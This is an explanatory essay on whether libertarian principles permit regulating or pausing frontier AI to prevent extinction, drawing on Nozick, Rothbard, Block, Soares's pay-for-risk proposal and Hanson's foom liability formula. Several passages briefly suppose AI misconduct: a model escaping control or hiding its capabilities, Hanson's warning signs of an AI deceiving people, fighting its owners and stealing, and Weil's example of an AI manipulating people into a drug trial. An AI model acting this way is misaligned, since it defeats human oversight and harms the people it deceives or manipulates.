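# Is regulating AI to prevent extinction compatible with libertarian principles?

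## The question and the people who disagree about it

Libertarianism is a family of political views that put individual liberty first and leave the state a small role, or none. Libertarians usually oppose licences, subsidies and bans, and many are enthusiastic about new technology. But in recent years some people who favour free markets and small government on most questions have asked the state to regulate, pause or ban the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because they think it could kill everyone. Other libertarians answer that this is the kind of government growth they have always resisted. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), who want companies to build AI as fast as possible, call these proposals statism.

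People disagree about whether the danger of extinction from AI is real, and about what libertarian principles would permit if it were. These disagreements are separate, since someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can still grant that a real one would justify a ban, and someone who is frightened of AI can still think the state has no right to stop it.

Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur who hosts the programme *Doom Debates*, has a libertarian background but welcomed the US government's action against a model made by the company Anthropic. Just after that action, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable* (June 2026), he answered "Totally" when the podcaster Nathan Labenz described Shapira's background as that of a "techno-optimist libertarian". Shapira had been campaigning since at least May 2024, when he joined a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters that he later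 discussed in *Why I'm Scared GPT-9 Will Murder Me* (2025).

His reason is his P(doom), the probability he gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (2026), Shapira put it at 50% by 2050. He counts as doom any outcome in which humanity permanently loses more than 99% of the value its future could have held, so the figure covers more than extinction. The estimate is rough. In *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?* (December 2023), he said 50% by 2040 and added that one could as well call it 10 to 90%. He doesn't object to people who say 12%. He chose 50% partly to distinguish his view from that of people who say 0.01%, which he finds indefensible.

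Shapira wants an immediate pause on building AI models more capable than today's frontier (most advanced) models, but he would leave existing ones in use. ChatGPT would keep running, and he would keep Fable too. Development would resume only once researchers had some theory of what a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks) would want and how it would settle down. He admits he would miss the next model. When his other host, Prakash Narayanan, objected that a pause would strand more than a trillion dollars of investment and cause a depression, Shapira replied that today's AI could still earn trillions from uses people have already found.

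Shapira gave the interviewer a one-word assent without setting out a political theory, and he says that policy is not really his "wheelhouse". In these interviews he defends the pause by citing the size of the danger and democratic consent, rather than deriving it from libertarian principles. Democratic consent will not satisfy every libertarian, since many hold that a majority has no more right to coerce a peaceful person than a single neighbour has. Whether his support for a pause is compatible with his libertarianism depends on which kind of libertarianism he means.

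### Two kinds of libertarian

Suppose a woman cuts hair for money in her kitchen without the licence her local law requires. Nearly all libertarians would leave her alone, but they would give different reasons.

Natural-rights libertarians believe that people have rights over themselves and their property that no one, including the state, may violate, even for good results. To them, the hairdresser and her customers have agreed to a trade, and an official who shuts her down is coercing people who have wronged nobody. That would be wrong even if licensing led to better haircuts. Many of them sum up their view in the non-aggression principle, under which people may use force only against someone who has started using or threatening it. Force against the hairdresser would be legitimate if she took payment and refused to cut a customer's hair, or attacked a customer with the scissors. A minimal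 state would use its police and courts to protect people from force, theft and fraud and to enforce contracts, but it would not require hairdressers to have licences.

Consequentialist libertarianism, often called classical liberalism, is the view that free markets and limited government are right because they work better than the alternatives. Such a libertarian objects to the licence because it raises prices and keeps poor people out of a trade while preventing few injuries, but would reconsider given good evidence that it prevented many.

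If a hairdresser pours bleach into a drain that empties into the garden next door, the neighbour bears an externality, a cost that falls on someone who did not agree to the activity that causes it. Natural-rights libertarians can object because the bleach damages the neighbour's property, and consequentialist libertarians can object because the hairdresser's prices leave out the cost of that damage. Advocates of state action on AI argue that AI companies are like the hairdresser and everyone else is like the neighbour. The obvious difference is that superintelligence has not yet harmed anyone, while the neighbour's garden is already ruined.

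### What the state might do

"Regulating AI" can mean very different amounts of coercion. From mildest to strongest, the measures at issue are these:

- Liability: courts make a developer pay for harm that its system has done.
- Disclosure: the law obliges developers to publish the results of safety tests and to report accidents, but stops nobody from building.
- Licensing: a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. This is prior restraint, which here means forbidding or licensing an activity before it has harmed anyone, as opposed to penalising harm afterwards.
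- A national pause: one government halts the building of more capable frontier models on its territory, most likely through compute governance, the tracking or restriction of the chips and data centres that developers use for training.
- An international ban backed by force: governments agree to stop everywhere, and act against anyone who carries on.

People who fear AI disagree about how strictly to restrict it. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports on a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous. Some wanted a pause timed for the last moment before the danger, some a pause until a regulator was in place, some a total stop, and some no pause at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to spread the idea that superintelligence would kill everyone, takes the strictest position. His *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, also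 from 2023, calls for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Shapira supports a similar treaty, democratically adopted, with airstrikes on a violator's data centre as the last step of enforcement. He distinguishes this sharply from vigilante violence, which he rejects.

All of these measures ultimately rely on force, since even a company that ignores a court's order to pay will eventually face a bailiff. But the people subject to that force change as the measures get stricter. Liability applies to someone who has already done damage, while the treaty could be enforced against people in a country that never signed it, who have so far hurt no one and may sincerely believe they never will.

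### How a libertarian subculture came to ask for a ban

The demand for a worldwide ban came largely from a social scene that was unusually hostile to government. The extropians were an online group of the 1990s, which *A double feature on the Extropians* describes as "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians". Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Yudkowsky belonged to the group, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, traces the present debate over AI risk to their mailing list, along with the rationalist community, the circle of people around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Some extropians rejected even a minimal state. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* calls them anarchists and quotes their advice to avoid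 "tax-extortion". Their greatest enemy was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that decides which medicines may be sold.

Yudkowsky's position was milder. In Cato Unbound's *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2011), he described himself as "a very small-'l' libertarian" and a "government-distrusting minarchist" (someone who wants a minimal state). He wrote that his libertarianism rests chiefly on the factual belief that about 90% of bright ideas for government programmes, such as mortgage guarantees, will do more harm than good because somebody will botch them or they will have side effects. Asking himself what would change his mind, he answered that he would not be a libertarian in a world of honest politicians and caring bureaucrats where such programmes worked.

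That makes him a consequentialist, at least by this account. He never held that state coercion was wrong whatever the results, so he didn't betray a principle when he called for a moratorium. But he still faces an awkward question of fact, which is why governments should be trusted with a worldwide ban on a technology if they spoil nine bright ideas in ten.

Alexander relays an answer that supporters of an AI regulator give to the "regulation-skeptical libertarians" of the tech industry. They argue that regulation predictably stops good things along with bad ones. The FDA keeps out dangerous drugs, but its delays kill people. San Francisco's planners prevent bad housing by approving very little housing at all. An AI regulator that worked this way would strangle progress, which is a dismal result if the worst AI can do is send more spam, but an acceptable one if AI can end the world. This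 argument makes the FDA, the agency the extropians hated most, a model for AI regulation because of the same excessive caution they objected to.

The argument is clever, but it works better for some measures than for others. One of its examples is shaky. Alexander writes that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it set up its nuclear regulator in 1975, but a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979. The larger problem is that overcautious regulation works only within the regulator's jurisdiction. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate, pointed out that a ban on AI, unlike a ban on housing, cannot tolerate exceptions, because a developer can train the model in Switzerland. Alexander's own position was considerably milder than Yudkowsky's. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that a century without advanced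 AI would end in death or steep decline at more than 50%, so he was willing to consider limited pauses but wary of permanent ones.

Several of the original extropians disagree with Yudkowsky, who debated three of them online in January 2026, Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with the pro-AI camp, More stressed the risk of not building advanced AI, saying that everyone alive is dying of old age and AI could help. Yudkowsky's opponents preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to his treaty, and defences such as vaccines to total control. Yudkowsky once promoted superintelligence and worked on making it friendly. He now regards that project as a failure, because developers cannot inspect the inner workings of the systems they produce. The change in his estimate of the danger accounts for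 much of his disagreement with his old friends.

### The argument in five premises

A libertarian case for stopping AI would have to go roughly as follows. This is a reconstruction, and neither Yudkowsky nor Shapira has put it in these words.

1. Force may be used to stop a violation of rights.
2. Imposing a grave risk of death on people who have not consented is such a violation.
3. Building superintelligence with present knowledge imposes that risk.
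4. Penalties after the fact cannot deter or repair it.
5. The state power needed to stop it would not be the greater threat to liberty.

If all five premises hold, the state may forbid superintelligence before anyone is harmed. The premises about rights matter most to natural-rights libertarians, who don't accept that good results justify coercion. A consequentialist could argue from the other three alone. Much of the disagreement is about premise 3, the only one that concerns the danger itself. David Manheim argued for a regulator in the 2023 debate and came to believe through it that most of the differences between the two camps were "predictive, rather than about values".

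Hardly any libertarians except pacifists reject premise 1. Anarchists accept the use of force but deny that a state should be the one to use it. Premise 2 troubles natural-rights libertarians more, because driving a car also puts strangers at some risk of death, and a rule against all such risk would forbid ordinary activities. They may say that a risk counts as aggression only when it threatens a particular person, or only when it exceeds some threshold.

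The accelerationists attack premise 3. Shapira (2025) says in *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* that they think superintelligence is unlikely to disempower humanity because that would be an exception to their rule that faster technology is always the best bet. Shapira is their opponent, and they probably wouldn't phrase it this way, but he shares their enthusiasm for most technology, and the debate has a segment on why he is "e/acc at Heart". Dean Ball, lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, doubts the premise on other grounds. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he says he thinks as a classical liberal and opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". In *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, a debate Shapira hosted, Ball said he did not believe the leading companies would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government. This prediction about companies'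 prudence does not cover a model that escapes control before release or hides what it can do.

Ball is also a critic of premise 4. He told Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that superintelligence might come soon, but that he preferred layers of technical defence and private governance to heavy regulation. Others who reject the premise favour permissionless innovation, the policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms as they appear. The essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* replies that builders of vastly superhuman AI may not get the repeated tries that engineers usually rely on, and may not learn of a fault until it is too late. Nor could victims sue if they were dead. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes the danger seriously, with a P(doom) of about 12% by Shapira's recollection, and wants to speed up defensive technology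 in particular. Premise 4 as worded rules out only penalties, so to answer him the argument needs the further claim that no private defence would be enough.

Critics of premise 5 agree on little else. In *DOOMER vs. BUILDER*, Shapira (2025) debated the software engineer Devin Elliot, who thinks that truly intelligent machines are a thousand years away and that even the spread of nuclear weapons is safer than centralised control. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, expected that a treaty strong enough to work would involve some degree of global tyranny. Alexander thought that fear was silly, because global treaties usually fail when countries don't sign or enforce them. Shapira concedes more. In the 2023 interview, he called the plan to put AI in a few trusted hands "fraught with peril" and said of the centralisation, "that sucks. But the alternative is worse." A consequentialist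 libertarian can accept this kind of defence if the estimates behind it are right, but a natural-rights libertarian would still want to know whose rights the enforcers would violate.

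## Whether imposing a risk of extinction violates rights

Murray Rothbard, an anarchist economist influential among American libertarians, would probably have rejected premise 2, that imposing a grave risk of death on people without their consent violates their rights. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, reprinted by Mises Daily as *The Right to Self-Defense*, he allows force only against an actual or directly threatened invasion of person or property. The threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" and shown by an overt act. Someone who pulls a gun on you and demands your wallet meets this test, but someone who gives you an angry look from across the street does not.

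Rothbard's reason was political. American prohibitionists defended the ban on alcohol as protection against crimes that drinkers might commit. He thought the same reasoning would justify the state in forcing everyone to take vitamins, on the theory that a lack of vitamins makes people irritable and so more likely to commit crimes. He therefore put the burden of proof on whoever uses defensive force, and in unclear cases he would let people carry on.

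A company that trains a frontier model threatens nobody in this sense, because its staff aren't targeting anyone and the harm may be years away. But a runaway AI could kill people without any further human choice, whereas drink, one of Rothbard's examples, leads to crime only if the drinker later chooses to commit one. Rothbard gave such choices so much weight that he held a speaker who urges a mob to burn and loot innocent of what the mob does. His requirement of an overt act also works better for a mugging, where the victim usually still has time to resist. If a superintelligence left people no time to resist, his rule would permit them to defend themselves only when it was too late.

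He does allow police to use force on a suspect before conviction, provided that they face trial as criminals themselves if the suspect turns out to be innocent. Officers could raid a data centre on these terms, but they would then have to prove that an unfinished model would have killed people.

Walter Block, an economist who follows Rothbard on most things, accepts that people may fly planes over other people's houses and run nuclear power stations, although both could kill bystanders, but he makes an exception for nuclear weapons. Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, brought geography into the debate about which weapons people may own. Their critics Fegley and Dominiak (2021), in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, say they would permit a weapon only if its owner could use it in self-defence without violating the rights of third parties.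 Nobody could use a nuclear weapon that way on Earth, so they count mere possession of one as aggression. Rothbard had made a similar point in a passage quoted by Mises Wire, where he argued that a rifleman can pick out the actual criminal but someone with a nuclear bomb cannot.

Whether Block's reason applies to AI depends on whether anyone can control the AI. A model that does what its owner wants has plenty of uses that hurt nobody, like the power station. A superintelligence that nobody could steer would have no such uses, because its owner could not confine the effects to people who had agreed to them, so Block's reason would seem to apply. Fegley and Dominiak object that he lets bystanders' feelings of being threatened decide what counts as aggression. Block answered them in 2023, and in *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control*, Fegley and Dominiak (2025) add that he wrongly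 treats possession as an action. This second objection would protect a company that only stores a dangerous model, though training one is plainly an action.

### The dilemma about risk

The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski has criticised the non-aggression principle for treating risk as all-or-nothing. He borrows an example from the economist David Friedman, in which someone puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at your head and pulls the trigger. If only actual harm violates rights, the player does you no wrong when the chamber is empty, but if every risk of harm violates rights, even driving is forbidden. Most people would weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the value of the activity, but the principle doesn't allow this.

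Rothbard can answer the revolver example because pointing a gun at someone is a direct threat. That answer applies less well to a man who keeps an unstable bomb in his cellar and hopes it won't explode, and the risk from AI is more like the risk from the bomb.

Tiny harms cause a similar problem. *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (Sobel 2012), which builds on work by the philosopher Peter Railton, describes an imaginary pollutant from cars, lawnmowers and toasters that makes people's skin itch once a year. If people own their bodies, and the strength of that right doesn't depend on how much harm an intruder does, then making a stranger itch needs as much justification as taking his spare kidney. Enforcing the right would close down much of the world's economy. Rothbard, though very relaxed about large uncertain harms, was very strict about small certain ones and came close to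 accepting this conclusion. Sobel quotes him calling for an injunction against anyone who puts pollutants into the air.

As a way out, Sobel recommends that libertarians let the amount of social good needed to justify an infringement depend on how serious it is. That would support premise 2, because no infringement is more serious than killing everyone. But it would also let AI companies defend the risk by citing the social good their systems might do, such as curing diseases, and rights would lose much of the firmness that attracts libertarians to them.

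### Nozick on risk and compensation

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the most detailed libertarian answer to this dilemma in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pictures a person's rights as a boundary and first asks why anyone should forbid crossing it, rather than allow it if the crosser pays full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off.

One reason is that no payment can make up for some injuries, so a rule that lets people cross someone's boundaries if they compensate him already excludes those injuries. Another is the fear that such a rule would allow people to cause. Suppose a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would spend the month afraid, and if he broke someone else's arm instead, nobody would compensate you for the fear. You would not feel this fear about a stranger who might take your car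 and compensate you fully. Nozick thinks the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding acts that spread fear among people who never become their victims. He also thinks it is unfair that someone who crosses a boundary first and pays later keeps the whole gain from an exchange the victim never agreed to.

He does not forbid every crossing without consent, because sometimes nobody can identify or reach the victim beforehand, and punishing every accident would make life insecure for everyone.

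Risk is harder, because someone has to say how small a chance of harm is still a violation. Nozick considers a rule under which an act violates a person's rights if

probability of harm × size of harm ≥ some fixed value.

The value is hard to set. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the value can be no higher than a penny. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million (an arbitrary figure), a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone reaches that limit, and nearly everything is forbidden. Nozick could not see a principled place to draw the line, and he said that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory that avoided drawing one.

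This leaves three ways to treat a risky act. A community can forbid it and punish it even when no harm results, allow it if the person responsible compensates those he actually harms, or allow it only if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk. For ordinary risks of death, Nozick suggests that the killer could pay the victim's estate, and that people could sell their right to this payment while alive. Extinction would kill the buyer and the payer too, so this arrangement would not work. Paying everyone for exposure is at least conceivable, and the AI researcher Nate Soares has proposed something like it for AI companies. If a company could not pay, the remaining option would be prohibition.

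### Is a laboratory more like the epileptic driver or the roulette player?

Nozick then argues that people who prohibit a risky activity must sometimes compensate the person they stop. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Almost everybody drives, and a ban seriously disadvantages him in a society built around cars, so those who gain safety from the ban must compensate him, for example by paying for taxis. But people owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. Nor do people who live near a factory owe its owner anything for stopping him from using an efficient but very risky process that will be harmless if all goes well.

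A frontier laboratory is more like that factory than like either man. It offers something of value, possibly even to the people it endangers, which the roulette player does not, and unlike the epileptic, it wants to do something that hardly anyone else does. For Nozick, people are disadvantaged if they end up worse off than people normally are, so a manufacturer who loses only his most profitable option is not disadvantaged. Under Shapira's pause, AI companies could keep selling their existing models, so they would probably be owed no compensation, even if their investors lost a lot of money.

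The companies could dispute the description of their work as a form of roulette. Nozick admits that almost any act is normal under some description. Roulette can be described as having fun and a risky process as earning a living, and training a superintelligence could likewise be described as doing research. Nozick also grants that a community might allow mining or railways because they are valuable, even if they endanger passers-by as much as some forms of roulette that it forbids. A company that believes it will cure cancer would want its work judged in the same way. But Nozick grants that in a society without a state, nobody would be entitled to judge which activities are valuable enough to allow.

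Recklessness would weaken a developer's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that, when private agencies enforce people's rights, Nozick would let the dominant agency suppress, without compensation, rivals whose recklessness poses a substantial risk to others. It would have to compensate the moderately risky rivals it disadvantages. If premise 3 is true, a developer who goes ahead anyway looks reckless.

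In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, Jared Warren (2026) argues that Nozick's treatment of risk is a mistake. Nozick needed it to show that a minimal state could grow out of anarchy without violating anyone's rights, as one protection agency became dominant and forbade risky ways of enforcing justice. Warren thinks the argument fails. He sympathises with Rothbard's complaint that once fear of risk justifies force, there is almost no limit to the force it justifies. He objects to letting the agency stop a procedure merely because it has too little information about the procedure's safety. He also doubts that anyone can calculate fair compensation for people who never agreed to a price.

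Warren replaces Nozick's principles with a distinction between starting an aggressive act, as a robber does when he tries to enter a house, and making one more likely, as known robbers do when they meet for pizza. Warren allows force only against someone who has started such an act. Training a model is not an attack on anybody, however dangerous it is, so the distinction seems to protect developers. This threatens premise 2 more than the failure of the argument for the state does, because a libertarian who rejects every state could still let anyone stop a roulette player in self-defence.

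Libertarian rights may not protect AI developers in a catastrophe. Some natural-rights theorists would permit violating rights to prevent one. Warren gives the example of a Professor Evil whose machine will destroy reality at the press of a button, and reports that natural-rights theorists disagree about such cases. Nozick declined to settle the matter. Block imagined Martians who would blow up the Earth if people adopted libertarian policies. Econlib's *Block's Epicycle* (2010) scornfully recounts that he would not accept the Earth's destruction and recast libertarianism as a theory about whom to punish. On that view, an official who closed an AI laboratory to save the world might deserve punishment and still have been right to act.

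A natural-rights libertarian who accepts the catastrophe exception doesn't need premise 2. But the exception Warren describes covers imminent catastrophes, and people disagree about whether one is coming.

### How probable the harm is, and who must prove it

In July 2024 Shapira debated the economist Robin Hanson, another of the old extropians. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira gives his own P(doom) as about 50% and Hanson's as under 1%. The reasons for the gap come from his *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, one debater's account that includes arguments he thought of afterwards.

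Hanson measures progress by how many human jobs AI has taken over. He extended that trend and thought general human-level AI could be a century away. Shapira looks at how many kinds of task AI can do and how well it does them, so he took self-driving cars seriously before they had put many drivers out of work. AI has become far more capable since 2024, which favours Shapira's measure, but Hanson's method counts progress only when it shows up in jobs.

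They also disagree about what makes growth speed up. Hanson credits culture, which lets people collect and spread innovations, and argues that it is hard for one part of the world to outgrow the rest. He expects many competing AIs rather than a single one that pulls far ahead. Shapira credits intelligence, which he thinks could rise far above the human level in a single system.

Hanson gets his low figure by multiplying probabilities. He says doom requires about seven things to go wrong together, including that an AI improves very rapidly, that its goals conflict with ours, and that nobody notices and shuts it down in time. If each is 50% likely and all are independent, the chance of all seven is 1 in 128, or about 0.8%. Shapira replies that they aren't independent, since an AI that improved very rapidly would also be hard to shut down. If the first is 50% likely and each of the others is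 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all seven rises to about 27%. The multiplication is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on what one assumes about independence.

Hanson would wait for warning signs in the jobs data before acting. Shapira compares this to tigers waiting for the Industrial Revolution before worrying about humans. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, a debate recorded in June 2026, Shapira (2026) still said that AI would likely cause extinction.

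The gap matters less for premise 2 than it seems. A 0.5% chance of killing everyone fits Hanson's "under 1%", but it is equivalent to playing Russian roulette with a 200-chamber gun pointed at every person alive. Nozick discusses a gun with 100,000 chambers and still assumes that others may stop the player, though he wonders whether they should compensate a player who has no other source of enjoyment. An American's chance of dying on the roads is roughly 1 in 8,000 a year. Hanson may mean something far below 0.5%. A P(doom) is also a judgement that no one can check the way they could count a gun's chambers.

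The economist Tyler Cowen thinks such judgements deserve little weight. In 2023 he complained that people who fear extinction from AI had no formal model of how it would happen that others could test against data, as they can for climate change. He also argued against a pause. He wrote that the results of AI are as impossible to foresee as those of the printing press were, so every detailed story about its future is unlikely, including the frightening ones. He thought a pause would not be safe either, because rivals such as China would carry on. In April 2025 he said that OpenAI's o3 model was already artificial general intelligence, but that people would take a long time to learn to use it properly.

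Cowen can fairly demand a model from someone who claims to know that the risk is 50%. But the lack of a model is not evidence that the risk is 0.5%, and if the future is as unpredictable as he says, he cannot rule out a disaster. His conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof, and libertarians disagree about that. Rothbard put it on whoever uses force. Nozick allowed people to stop someone from using a private method of justice if they did not know it was safe, which puts the burden on the risk-taker.

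Max More, the extropian philosopher, sides with Rothbard. In 2004 he proposed the proactionary principle as a reply to the precautionary principle, under which a new technology should wait until its makers show that it is safe. He wants those who would restrict a technology to prove their case and to count the benefits that would be lost. But he also wants measures to be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm, and he gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones. Someone who accepted Shapira's 50% could apply this principle and still favour a pause. More himself does not accept that figure, and he was still arguing against Yudkowsky in January 2026.

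### Displacement by lawful trade

AI could also ruin people without violating anyone's rights. Suppose AIs become better and cheaper than people at every job, and nobody steals, cheats or attacks. Employers stop hiring humans, wages fall below the cost of food, and people with savings live on those until they run out. AIs, or the few people who own them, outbid everyone else for land and energy. Every sale is voluntary, but the population shrinks because most people can no longer afford to raise children. Shapira compares this to what happened to horses, which dropped out of the economy once people no longer needed them for transport.

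Rothbard would have to let this happen. In the chapter that Mises Daily reprints, he concludes that a shopkeeper who loses his income to a boycott would be a criminal if he used violence to break it up. The same applies to losing customers to a better competitor. Nozick likewise says that an act can't be banned just because it makes other people worse off; it must cross the boundary of their rights. Hanson hopes that the law would protect humans in a society of AIs, but a libertarian legal system would protect their property, not the price of their labour. Someone with shares in AI companies might do very well, but someone who could offer only his labour would be in the position of the horse.

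A consequentialist libertarian can call this outcome a disaster and ask whether a tax or a ban would do less harm. Nozick's version of natural rights also leaves a little room to object, because he limits how much of the natural world anyone may own. For example, the owner of a desert's only water hole may not charge whatever he likes. If AIs bought up so much land that other people could not live, Nozick might say they had exceeded their rights, but by then most of the displacement would already have happened.

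## Liability, insurance and defensive technology instead of a ban

A libertarian could accept that AI companies are putting everyone at grave risk and still oppose a ban, because libertarians prefer to allow dangerous activities and make people pay for any harm they cause. According to Premise 4, this would not work for superintelligence, because penalties after the fact could neither deter the harm nor repair it.

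Natural-rights libertarians prefer liability because it leaves people alone until they have wronged somebody, and consequentialists prefer it because it uses what the developer knows. A company that has to pay for its accidents will look for precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent, whereas a regulator knows less about the technology and loses little by forbidding something useful. The law professor Gabriel Weil applies this reasoning to AI in *Your AI Breaks It?*. He argues that no regulation short of a worldwide ban could make frontier models safe, because safety is still an unsolved research problem. Under liability, if a model's benefits outweigh its risks, the developer can pay for the harm and carry on.

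The risk of extinction is an unusually large externality. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, points out that companies capture much of the gain from a dangerous technology but bear only a fraction of the risk. The rest falls on people in every country and on people not yet born, who cannot sue. A bakery that keeps its neighbours awake can negotiate with them, but an AI company would have to negotiate with eight billion people.

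The case for making companies bear this cost can rest entirely on the interests of people now alive. Shulman and Thornley count only those people in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Working from published estimates, they put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The Treasury lecture cites the economist Charles Jones, who estimates in his baseline case that purely selfish people would want to spend more than 8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI.

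### Paying for the risk in advance

In 2023 Nate Soares set out his proposal for AI companies in libertarian terms. Suppose a man owns $1 million and gambles with a machine that could do $10 million of damage. He keeps any winnings, but his neighbours bear most of the loss if the gamble fails. Soares regards this as a form of theft. The man is judgment-proof, meaning he couldn't pay the damages a court could award, so they don't fully deter him. Insurance normally solves this problem. A hundred people who each have a 1% chance of doing ten times more damage than they can afford can pool their money to cover whoever does it.

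Liability and insurance don't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Insurers would sell cheap policies against it, knowing they would never have to pay out. Soares concludes that a company should pay the people it would endanger for their consent in advance, and should stop if it can't afford to.

One reader estimated the premium by multiplying the probability of the disaster by the loss. The reader took a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, and valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, or about $2,000 trillion. Dividing the result by the 77 years then left in the century gives the annual premium in the first row below. The other rows change only the probability.

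| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Chance × loss | Premium per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $7.6 trillion | about $100 billion |
| 1% | $20 trillion | about $260 billion |
| 50% | $1,000 trillion | about $13 trillion |

Even the smallest premium is about equal to the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put at an annualised $100 billion by July 2026. The industry might be able to pay it, since the two companies would share the bill with Google and others, and their revenue is growing fast. At 1% the premium is 2.6 times the two companies' revenue, and at 50% it is 130 times their revenue and more than a tenth of world output. Shapira's 50% covers only the period to 2050, and collecting the money by then would take more than $40 trillion a year.

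The size of the loss is also debatable. At $10 million a life, the loss of eight billion people comes to $80,000 trillion, forty times the reader's figure. Using that amount would multiply everyone's premium by forty, so Hanson, who puts the probability under 1%, would still charge a small fraction of what Shapira would. They don't disagree about the value of a life, and putting a price on the risk doesn't resolve their disagreement about its probability.

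Critics replied that anyone could invent an externality. A preacher, for example, could demand payment from gay couples by claiming that they expose the city to God's anger. Defenders of the scheme answered that the preacher is wrong about the facts, and that courts exist to settle such disagreements. That answer works for the preacher's claim, but many AI developers would say the risk of extinction is imaginary too, and a court would have no past cases to judge it by. On the reader's figures, anyone with more than a 1-in-25-million chance of ending the world would owe $1 million a year, but no court could distinguish a chance that small from zero.

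Whoever set the probability would therefore have a lot of discretion, and many people became libertarians because they expect officials to abuse it. Soares suggested using large prediction markets, where people bet money on what will happen. But nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die, so the odds would probably understate the danger.

Some people would not accept a 16% chance of death for any sum. Someone with $50 million, for example, may refuse because they have little use for more money. If the company needs everyone's consent, each such person has a veto. A natural-rights libertarian might say that rights exist to give people this veto. A court could set the price instead, but then the company would be taking something its owner had refused to sell.

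Companies might also offer to pay in future wealth. A company that expected to keep 10% of whatever a superintelligence created could settle its bill by promising to keep only 9%. That 1% might nominally be worth far more than $100 billion, but the company would give up nothing today and everyone would remain in the same danger. Refusing such promises, however, could stop a project with a 0.38% chance of disaster and a 99% chance of enormous benefit. Soares would allow some borrowing against success, but he wondered whether it should cover only the value that a company itself adds, because a safer rival might deliver the same benefits a little later.

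Soares answered his critics that he was making a point about theft, not drafting a policy. Ideally, he would have everyone refuse to trade with companies that didn't pay, so that no violence was needed. But no institution exists that could organise this, while states have managed something similar with nuclear weapons. Soares had worked on technical safety for years, partly because he expected governments to fail, and turned to them when the research made little progress. He now asks for a worldwide shutdown enforced by states, as a last resort that he doubts will work. One libertarian critic thought this doubt defeated the proposal, arguing that getting millions of voters to choose a good government is at least as hard as getting them to pay for safety directly.

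### Paying for near misses

Nobody can sue after extinction, but victims could sue after a smaller accident of the same kind. Hanson builds on this in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that its owners lose control. Hanson thinks that for every such catastrophe there would be many near misses, as when an AI tries to hide its plans and fails. He would make developers strictly liable for harm in these cases, meaning that they would pay however careful they had been, as the owner of a pet tiger does. They would also have to carry insurance. The damages would be

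D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum above zero, F is a multiplier above one, and N is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm. Hanson lists eight. The AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, had negligent monitors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property.

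Suppose M is $1 million, F is 2, and an AI does $9 million of damage. If the AI showed none of the signs, its developer owes $10 million. With five signs the developer owes $320 million, and with all eight, $2.56 billion. Hanson meant the policy to suit people who disagree about the danger. If AIs rarely misbehave in these ways, developers pay little extra, and if they often do, developers owe large damages before a catastrophe happens. Yudkowsky said he could see the policy helping if it were enforced worldwide.

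Weil would do something similar through the existing courts. When a driver hits someone, a court asks whether he was speeding, but not whether he needed such a large car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer ran the standard safety tests but not whether it should have trained the model at all. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm even if it had been careful. To deter disasters too large to insure, Weil would add punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. He imagines an AI that runs a drug trial, cannot find enough volunteers honestly, and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and for having risked a far larger disaster.

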